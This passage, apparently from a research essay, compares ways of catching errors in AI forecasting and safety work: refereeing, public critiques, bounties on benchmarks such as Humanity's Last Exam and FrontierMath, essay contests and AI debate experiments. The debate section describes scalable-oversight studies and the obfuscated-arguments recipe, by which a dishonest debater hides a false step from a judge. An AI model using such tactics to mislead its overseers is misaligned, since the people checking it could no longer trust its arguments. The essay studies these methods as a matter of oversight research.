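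FutureSearch's involvement is the closest thing to a test of expert review before publication. Its forecasters missed the problems, which is some evidence against Cowen's view. However, Lifland had mainly asked them for numbers, whereas a journal would have asked referees whether the model was sound.

The one strong piece of evidence for publishing first is titotal's own account. He had been happy to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, and a video about it got millions of views. Publicity clearly led him to examine this forecast. Testing whether publicity generally attracts such critics would require listing AI forecasts before anyone knew which would be criticized, then counting how many got a critic who read the code.

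There is also too little evidence to conclude that no journal could have matched the critic's effort. He worked in his spare time and said he was no expert on AI. An editor might have found someone with the same skills, or even asked him, though that reviewer might not have put as much work into a confidential report.

Running the code wasn't enough to find the problems. One forecaster ran it before titotal did and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because the curve looked suspicious. After reading titotal's critique, the forecaster admitted to having missed how strange the curve was, along with many of the other issues. If titotal had not reviewed the model, Johnson or somebody else might have found the same errors, or they might still be in the model.

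A single success is very weak evidence of how often public critique works. Even if only one flawed forecast in ten got a critic like titotal, there would still be occasional successes like this one, and people hear about the successes.

### The cost of finding errors late

Even if public readers would eventually find everything that referees find, referees might still be worth having because they read the work before it is published. The critique appeared between two and three months after AI 2027. In the first few weeks, according to the group, almost a million people visited the website and 166,000 watched an interview about it. Catching the errors before publication would have spared these readers a faulty graph and an overconfident model.

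Refereeing delays the sound parts of a work along with the errors. Six months of refereeing would have delayed AI 2027 until October 2025. By then, at one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting horizon would have grown from 15 minutes to about 38, so the forecast would have needed updating before publication.

Some errors took much longer to correct than to find. After the critique, Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on parameters chosen by intuition, but he worried that readers outside his community would then dismiss the forecast. The group added such a disclaimer in December, about six months after the critique. An editor could have required one before publication.

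Finding the errors earlier might not have changed the story's date, however. Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. Lifland's revised model of June 2025 still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027.

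## Contests and bounties checked by later audits

AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 after he finished his critique. A bounty programme offers money in advance to attract people who would not otherwise look for errors. Somebody has to check the same material afterwards to learn what share of the errors they found. The clearest cases concern benchmarks (sets of questions for testing AI systems) rather than research papers.

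One of these benchmarks is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. If a question's official answer is wrong, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong, so errors make the best systems look worse than they are.

### How wrong answers got into the exam

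*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to write questions for testing AI models. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. Contributors had to try each question on several leading AI models, and could submit it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test.

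The test that kept out easy questions also let in almost any question with a wrong official answer, because a model that solved it correctly would not match that answer and the software would record a failure. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27 percent. The real share may have been different, partly because some attempts were probably drafts of the same question, but the filter must have raised the share of wrong answers.

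Human reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in two rounds. Their instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question and didn't require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five. They mainly checked that each question was hard, precise and original. The design of the review therefore made the first of the four links in catching an error weak.

The organisers knew this and added a bounty. According to Scale AI's description of the terms, it covered major errors in a question or its answer but not typos, and only the first person to report an error could be paid. The organisers made every decision and did not guarantee payment, so someone could prove an answer wrong and receive nothing. Anyone who posted an error in public was disqualified.

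The bounty closed on 21 March 2025. According to the exam's results page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed every error that participants had correctly reported. They also removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web, and replaced some of the removed questions with ones from a reserve pool. The page doesn't give the number of errors reported. Participants may never have seen the reserve questions, so any errors in those shouldn't count as errors they missed.

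### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, published its own check of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29 percent of the questions had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by the published literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, writes that FutureHouse examined 321 text-only questions with its own literature-searching AI agent and some independent experts. Published research contradicted around 30 percent of the answers and supported around 50 percent. The verdict on the remaining 20 percent or so depended on how one interpreted the question.

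FutureHouse had some interest in showing that its agent worked. Also, an answer that contradicts the literature isn't always wrong. Phan and colleagues point out that some contributors based their questions on their own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't confirm. Other questions asked for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer looking for a perfect answer could object to a sound question.

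In response, the organisers had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and let the original authors reply to objections. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the estimate rose to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's result.

Neither accepting any single objection nor requiring reviewers to agree is clearly better. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5 percent of sound questions, independently of one another, about 14 percent of sound questions will draw at least one objection. Requiring agreement removes most of these false alarms, but it can also miss a real error that only one specialist can recognise. Phan and colleagues report cases of the opposite kind, in which one reviewer knew of an old paper that confirmed a disputed answer.

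The choice of rule would also change the share of errors the bounty is judged to have found. Suppose that participants had already removed 30 errors from the part of the exam that FutureHouse examined. If 18 percent of the 321 remaining questions were wrong, the bounty would have found 30 of 88 errors, or 34 percent. If 29 percent were wrong, it would have found 30 of 123, or 24 percent. The 30 is invented, and nobody can calculate the real rate unless the organisers publish the true number.

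In February 2026, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its official answer and the accompanying explanation. AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts decided which questions to keep. They passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

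More than 27 percent of the exam was probably sound. Many of the revisions may have changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

One can estimate the share of questions with more important changes from the test scores in the same paper. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models, and their results table gives the scores of seven on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and separately on those where the team had changed the question or the answer. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then

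gain on all questions = share of questions changed × gain on changed questions.

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the changed questions, which implies that the team had changed 26 percent of all the questions. The same calculation gives 26 percent for four other models, and 24 and 29 percent for the last two.

Not all of these changes corrected wrong answers. In computer science, nearly all the faults in question wording concerned notation or formatting. The higher scores also don't prove that the new answers are right, because the team used AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Replacing an official answer with the one the models give will raise their scores whether or not it is correct. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk.

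Some of the corrections are themselves debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by letting a second model draft its next words. The main model accepts a drafted word with probability

min(1, P(main model) / P(drafting model)),

where each P is the probability that a model gives to that word. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The contributor's answer was slightly below one, because graphics chips round their calculations differently in the two stages. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly one, as the formula implies. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate might well get the contributor's answer.

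| Check | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' general audit | Sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with the answer, after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in biology and chemistry | Answer conflicted with the literature | About 29% |
| Organisers' second look | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed, after the author's reply | About 18% |
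| Same, stricter rule | Same | One expert disagreed | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text-only questions | Auditors changed the question or answer | About 26% (calculated) |

The first figure is based on only 200 questions, so it could easily be five points too high or too low. Still, every row shows a substantial number of errors that remained after review and, in the later audits, after the bounty too. The organisers have since published HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to criticism. According to Scale Labs, its latest release came out in September 2026, about a year and a half after the bounty closed.

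### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, created it with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed the problems before Epoch AI used them. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, Epoch AI said that second reviews of a random sample had found errors needing correction in about one problem in 20.

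In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the resulting new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42 percent of problems.

The changelog shows where this number comes from. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, removed 12 and kept a total of 338, so the old version had 350 and the new one dealt with errors in 147. The hardest problems were no worse than the rest:

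| Problems | Old total | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

If the true error rate had been one in 20, only 17 or 18 of the 350 problems would have needed attention. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the second reviewers noticed about 12 percent of the errors (5 divided by 42). But Epoch AI added problems after 2024, including all of Tier 4, and the early reviewers may have counted only the more serious errors. Their detection rate could therefore have been well above 12 percent.

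The early estimate probably failed because the second reviewers were too similar to the first. A second review gives a good estimate of the remaining errors only if it finds nearly all of them. Another mathematician with limited time is likely to overlook the same subtle mistake in a problem that takes days to solve. In 2026, AI systems could solve many of these problems, so whenever a system's answer differed from the official one, Epoch AI had a reason to recheck that problem.

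Unlike HLE, FrontierMath relied on private checking. Only 12 of its 338 problems are public, because AI companies could train their systems on any that were published. A public bounty would therefore have covered very few of the problems. Epoch AI also corrected the benchmark itself, which makes its audit less independent than FutureHouse's, though an organisation has little reason to exaggerate the errors in its own product.

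### From test questions to research papers

These error rates don't transfer directly to AI safety papers. HLE's filter favoured questions with wrong official answers, and its reviewers had a few minutes for each question, while a conference referee normally spends hours on a paper. Benchmark questions are also much easier to audit, because each has one short official answer that an auditor can check by solving the question independently. A paper on deceptive AI may contain a proof, an experiment and an argument about future systems, and most of these have no short answer to check.

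The warning about second reviews does apply to papers. If one more referee read some of a journal's accepted papers and found errors in 5 percent, the true rate could still be several times higher. The AI checks of conference papers described earlier more closely resemble the 2026 audits, although they also miss some errors.

### Paying more for worse errors

Psychologists have tried paying people to find errors in published research. The ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) began in February 2024, and Malte Elson, one of its founders, described its terms in a *Nature* column that May. A reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that increases with the seriousness of the errors found. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds at most minor errors.

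Unlike HLE's bounty, the basic fee pays the reviewer to read closely even if the paper turns out to be sound. When Elson wrote, 13 of nearly 60 invited groups of authors had agreed to take part, and the only finished review had found minor errors. A single review provides almost no information about how common errors are. Even a hundred might underestimate the error rate, because authors who suspect their paper is wrong have good reason to decline.

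The size of the bonus affects which suspicions a reviewer reports. Imagine a paper with ten errors and a reviewer who has noticed 20 suspicious passages. Four of them have a 90 percent chance of being errors, six have a 50 percent chance and ten have a 10 percent chance. On average, 7.6 of the 20 will be real errors, and the reviewer has overlooked the other 2.4. Writing up a report takes $20 worth of time, so a reviewer who cares only about money will report a passage when

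chance that it is an error × payment per error > $20.

| Payment per confirmed error | Passages reported | Real errors found | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 4 | 3.6 | 36% | 0.4 |
| $50 | 10 | 6.6 | 66% | 3.4 |
| $250 | 20 | 7.6 | 76% | 12.4 |

When the payment doubles from $25 to $50, people find three more errors and raise three more false alarms, which is probably worth it. When it rises to $250, they find only one more error and raise nine more false alarms, each of which somebody has to examine. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025) describes software bounties in which companies pay according to how severe a security flaw is, but only after reviewers have validated the report.

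One remedy is to charge reviewers for false alarms. If a reviewer loses $30 for each rejected report, the ten weakest suspicions aren't worth reporting even with a $250 payment. Each would bring in $25 on average but cost $47 in time and expected penalties. The outcome is the same as with a $50 payment and no penalty. However, a penalty may also deter people who are right but don't trust the judges.

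Higher pay could also persuade the reviewer to reread the paper and find some of the 2.4 overlooked errors, an effect the table doesn't include. Competition weakens this incentive. If five people find the same error and only the first gets paid, a $250 reward is worth $50 to each on average. Paying by severity also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate small mistakes, and it requires judges to decide how serious each error is as well as whether it exists.

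### Prizes for arguments

Like bounties, essay contests pay critics, but they reward different things. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on the probability that someone would develop human-level AI by 2043, or the probability that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. More than a hundred people or teams entered. The judges, who worked for Open Philanthropy, looked for essays that informed their thinking.

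One of the two first prizes went to *AGI and the EMH*, which argued that real interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected AI to transform the economy soon. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and dangerous. A judge could learn a lot from both essays and still think their conclusions were wrong. Neither prize shows that Open Philanthropy had made an error, and an essay that found a real error could have lost because the judges didn't recognise it.

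The effective altruism movement's 2022 criticism contest attracted more than 300 entries. Its judges wanted criticism that was important, constructive, clear, new and aware of earlier work. Entrants could criticize anything from a charity's calculations to the movement's philosophy, so nobody could have listed the errors in advance. AI-Plans, a website that collects proposals for making AI safe, later ran smaller contests for criticism of those proposals. Critics could point out a false step in a plan or argue that it would fail for reasons nobody can test yet.

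These contests can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The judges rank the entries instead of ruling on each claim, so nobody counts the errors found, and nobody audits the target afterwards to count the errors present. Comparing the judges' opinions before and after they read the entries wouldn't help much. If an essay moved a judge's estimate of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent, it may have corrected an error or introduced one.

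Some entries came close to error-hunting. The two top prizes in the 2022 contest went to a review of the cost-effectiveness model used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and an outside review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Both examined a specific piece of work that others could check again. An auditor could go through the same GiveWell spreadsheet cell by cell, list the errors and count how many the prizewinner had found.

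## Debates, with and without a known right answer

A critic who enters a contest or claims a bounty usually works alone, and the judges hear only one side. The external reviewers of MIRI's papers also wrote separate reports, so neither had to defend an objection against the other. In a debate, an opponent can answer each claim before anyone rules on it. This might expose errors that a single reader misses, and also show that some objections are wrong.

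Most experiments on debate come from research on supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### Judges who haven't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on hard questions about science-fiction stories. A judge who had not read the story saw a question and two possible answers, one of them right. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one answer. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, in an arrangement called consultancy, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half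 the time.

The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of humans, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies, a difference chance could easily explain. The researchers added the consultancies several months into the study, and the pool of participants changed, so part of the ten-point gap between human debates and human consultancies may have other causes.

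Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. Their 21 human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates, 78 percent after consultancies, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed, and 60 percent with no help. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts while more persuasive advisers led to less accurate ones, which is good evidence that having an opponent matters.

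However, the judges could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A critic of a research paper can quote it too, but may also have to argue about experiments that nobody has run.

### Newer results are mixed

The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions, instead of fiction. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after AI debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancies.

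*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without a text hidden from the judges to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy.

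The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed coins would on average have risen from 41.3 to 50 percent. The percentages before and after the debate are consistent with 38 and 53 right answers from 92 judges, and 92 coin-tossers would get at least 53 right about one time in eleven. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 percent accuracy. Letting human judges discuss the debate added nothing.

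AI judges sometimes did worse after a debate. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

| Experiment | Judges | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
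|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |
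| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% (adviser), 85% (debate) | 77% | 79% |

Carro and colleagues also list earlier negative results. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about stories, and a 2024 study by Kenton and others found that when debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. A referee normally argues for what they believe, so debate's lead over ordinary consultancy doesn't show that two opponents find more errors than one honest expert. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies a closer equivalent to refereeing, "open consultancy", in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

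The two experts can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a weak AI judge did better in 10 of 12 conditions when two stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated, although stronger judges tended to benefit more from debate. In one test on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judge did best when the two models answered separately, without interacting. Some of that exam's official answers are wrong, which may have distorted the scores.

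### Right verdicts and located errors

All these experiments measure whether the judge picks the right answer. The judge knows that exactly one of two answers is wrong and can be right half the time by guessing. Someone reviewing a paper doesn't know whether it contains an error, and has to find the faulty step as well as suspect that there is one. A judge may pick the right answer because one debater sounded evasive, but that wouldn't help an author fix a proof.

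The wrong verdicts reveal more about how an opponent helps. Michael and colleagues examined each one and assigned it one or more causes. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in human debates and 25 in human consultancies. In 13 of those 25 consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence.

But in 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater didn't make good use of important evidence, and in nine the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In six, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In terms of the four links, an opponent makes it more likely that somebody notices and reports an error, but the opponent can also miss it, and the judge may not act on the report.

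### When both sides know there is a flaw

An opponent can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Debate update*, they describe it happening in OpenAI experiments where people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that it is prime, and gives two reasons:

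1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater can prove the conclusion false, so at least one of the reasons must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano write that the honest debater can't tell which, because knowing would mean being able to factor the number.

The example contains a small error. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one below its square root and one above. If X is below the square root, reason 2 must be false, and if X is above it, reason 1 must be false. To find a false reason, the honest debater only has to compare X with the square root. Limiting reason 2 to numbers between X and the square root repairs the example, and the general argument doesn't depend on it. Two commenters under the post discussed the example, but neither mentioned the error.

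Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise, the first is. The debater can similarly split each assertion in two again, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false.

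If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. The flawed argument would therefore pass all 20 checks 98 percent of the time, while a sound one would always pass. If the judge initially thought the two were equally likely, 20 successful checks would raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50 percent to only 50.5 percent.

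Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples but did not report how often these fooled judges. When a commenter asked whether they had had other experts look for the flaws in the arguments, the answer was "Not systematically". The flaws may therefore have been easier to find than the debaters thought.

Another commenter suggested making both debaters write out their whole arguments first, so that each could search the other's for a flaw. The reply was that this works only if the argument is short enough to write down. Most research papers meet that condition. For example, once a counterexample to the resampling theorem showed that its proof had a flaw somewhere, readers could search the proof line by line. Flaws are harder to find when a conclusion rests on years of experience, or on more calculations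 than anyone can check. Carro and colleagues mention a set of debate rules from 2025 meant to reduce this problem for AI debaters.

### Researchers arguing without an answer key

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of chatroom conversations between its researchers and people from other groups who disagreed with them, mostly about how AI would develop and how hard it would be to align. MIRI left the logs almost unedited, which makes them unusually good evidence of how such arguments go. But the participants didn't answer a fixed set of questions before and after the conversations, so there is no measure of how far their views moved.

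In one conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, discussed recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly making themselves better) and consequentialism (choosing actions for their results). According to one reader's summary, Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended both as useful abstractions, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least messier to apply to the real world than Yudkowsky believed. The summary describes their disagreement but doesn't identify a false statement that either could have corrected.

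Yudkowsky's conversation with Paul Christiano came closer to a test. Christiano expected AI progress to be more gradual than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, and said that if the report was true, it seemed to falsify Christiano's view of current AI. But he said he was having trouble finding out how many frames an earlier system, MuZero, would have needed. Without that number, they couldn't calculate the size of the jump. They would also have needed to agree beforehand on how big a jump Christiano's view allowed. Yudkowsky was willing to give ground, having earlier volunteered a different result as slight evidence for Christiano, but that didn't show an error in his own view. MIRI's summaries of the final conversations list their topics but no conceded mistakes.

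The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, measured how far participants' views moved during a debate about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

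All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, a change the debate hadn't caused. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, so that revision may have been a correction. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.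 The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so measured by the mean, they moved away from the worried group.

The clearest error in this account of the updates is a typo in one sceptic's original estimate, which is the only reason the estimate went up.

The project was much better at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 percent for the worried group and 90 percent for the sceptics. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's final median probability of catastrophe by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, which is roughly 23 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics. Combining medians like this is crude, but it shows that the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI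 arrived.

Neither figure is an error by the standards used here. If someone had multiplied 88 percent by 23 percent and got 2 percent, an opponent could have pointed out the mistake, and the person would probably have conceded it within minutes. Similarly, in the written exchange over AI 2027, the forecasters conceded that a graph was misleading but kept their preferred growth curve.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

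Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they converged so little. The sceptics gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which can be reasonable even when they can't find a faulty step. If an argument has 30 steps, each independently 96 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29 percent. But a sceptic who applied this rule would also doubt many long arguments that are sound, and the debate had no known right answer to show whether this was one of them.

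## What the record of corrections leaves out

Nobody had a list of correct answers to check the debates about AI risk against, and people who compare review mechanisms usually don't have one either. They judge each mechanism by the errors it is known to have caught, which favours mechanisms that work in public. When a referee finds a mistake, the author can correct it before anyone else sees the paper, but a comment that points out a mistake stays under the post for years. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, and here it means that the sample contains only errors that somebody found and put on record.

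### An invented example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a batch of forum posts contains 100 errors and a batch of papers submitted to a conference contains another 100. Readers look closely at one post in ten and notice 60 percent of the errors in those posts, so they catch 6 of the 100. They report all 6 in comments. Referees read every paper and catch 25 percent of the errors. The authors fix all 25 before publication, and the referees' reports stay private.

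Anyone counting public catches would find six for the forum and none for the referees, who actually caught four times as many. Now suppose that readers look closely at 70 percent of the posts:

| | Comments, few close readers | Comments, many close readers | Refereeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts or papers that people read closely | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of errors that close readers notice | 60% | 60% | 25% |
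| Errors caught | 6 | 42 | 25 |
| Catches the public can see | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| Errors left | 94 | 58 | 75 |

The forum now does catch more errors than the referees, but the public count also favored it when it caught far fewer. Some conferences publish their referees' reports, which makes the count less lopsided but still inaccurate. If a fifth of the 25 errors the referees caught became public, the count would be six for the forum with few close readers and five for the referees, and the two mechanisms would look about equally good.

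Missed errors are also easier to see in refereed papers. Suppose later readers find four of the 75 errors in the published papers. People will remember refereeing for four failures and no successes. If the errors are spread evenly, the posts that nobody read closely contain 90 errors, but none of these counts against the forum until somebody finds it.

### Errors in conference papers

Errors that get past conference referees often leave little trace even after someone finds them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that journals can attach a correction to a paper or force a retraction, while the largest machine-learning conferences generally can't. These conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and they leave withdrawal to the authors. ICLR lets researchers comment publicly on submissions, but few people see the comments.

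In one of their examples, a researcher found that the paper introducing an algorithm for training neural networks had compared it with a badly tuned version of the standard method. The researcher recorded this only on Twitter because they thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it.

Another example comes from alignment research. A 2020 OpenAI paper on learning from human feedback discussed best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring system picks the best. The paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model's output from its original distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

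log n − (n − 1)/n

Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. For example, suppose a model has two possible answers, equally likely, and one is better. Picking the best of 16 samples gives the worse answer only if all 16 samples are the worse answer, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. The true divergence is therefore almost exactly log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84. The error should be much smaller for long answers that almost never repeat, so it may have had little effect in practice. Several influential studies used the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had rechecked those studies' results.

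One proposal is for conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where referees would judge criticism of published papers and the conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they criticize. The criticized authors would take part in the review. This could help, because critiques published elsewhere get little attention. For example, a critique in the online journal *Distill* of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2 percent as many citations as the paper.

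Refutations can also be wrong. The critics of one defence against adversarial examples first claimed that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A track with referees might catch such mistakes, but it would need referees who check experiments carefully, and the original papers lacked those.

The proposal rests largely on anecdotes, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and several are about their own refutations. The track also wouldn't provide a fair count of errors. It would reject critiques of minor details and favour those of influential papers, so an error in an obscure paper would still go unrecorded. It would also leave out errors that referees caught before publication.

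### METR's correction

Even a well-documented correction can omit the fact that matters most for comparing review mechanisms, which is who found the mistake. METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent AI systems' time horizons by up to 20 percent, is an example. METR models a system's chance of completing a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The penalty term that had slipped into the fit was proportional to β², so it made the curves too flat. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If the curve falls too gently from there, it reaches 50 percent at too long a task, and the estimated horizon is too high. For weak systems the penalty tended to have the opposite effect.

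METR explained all this in a note two and a half weeks after the fix. Its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a one-line entry about the correction. Neither names the person who noticed the mistake.

An outsider could have found the penalty, because METR publishes its analysis code and data. By February 2026 somebody had reworked the statistical model in a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who works with METR replied that they had recently built something very similar. Either project could have exposed the penalty, but there is no evidence that either did. The correction is a success for informal review if an outsider found the penalty, but if an employee found it while working on the code, the correction provides little evidence about any of the mechanisms compared here.

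How long the fix took is also uncertain. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, so if the penalty was there from the start, it went uncorrected for a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 about five weeks before the fix but left the penalty in place.

Some reasonable modelling choices affect the estimate more than this mistake did. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to about seven. In another test, METR changed the data so that the same system had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the system's performance, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to accommodate failures on easy tasks. A list of corrections would include the penalty but leave out both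 results, since neither involves a clear mistake.

### Ord's post on reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *How well does RL scale*, which drew long discussions on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Ord argued that using more computing power for this training improves models far less than letting them reason longer about each question.

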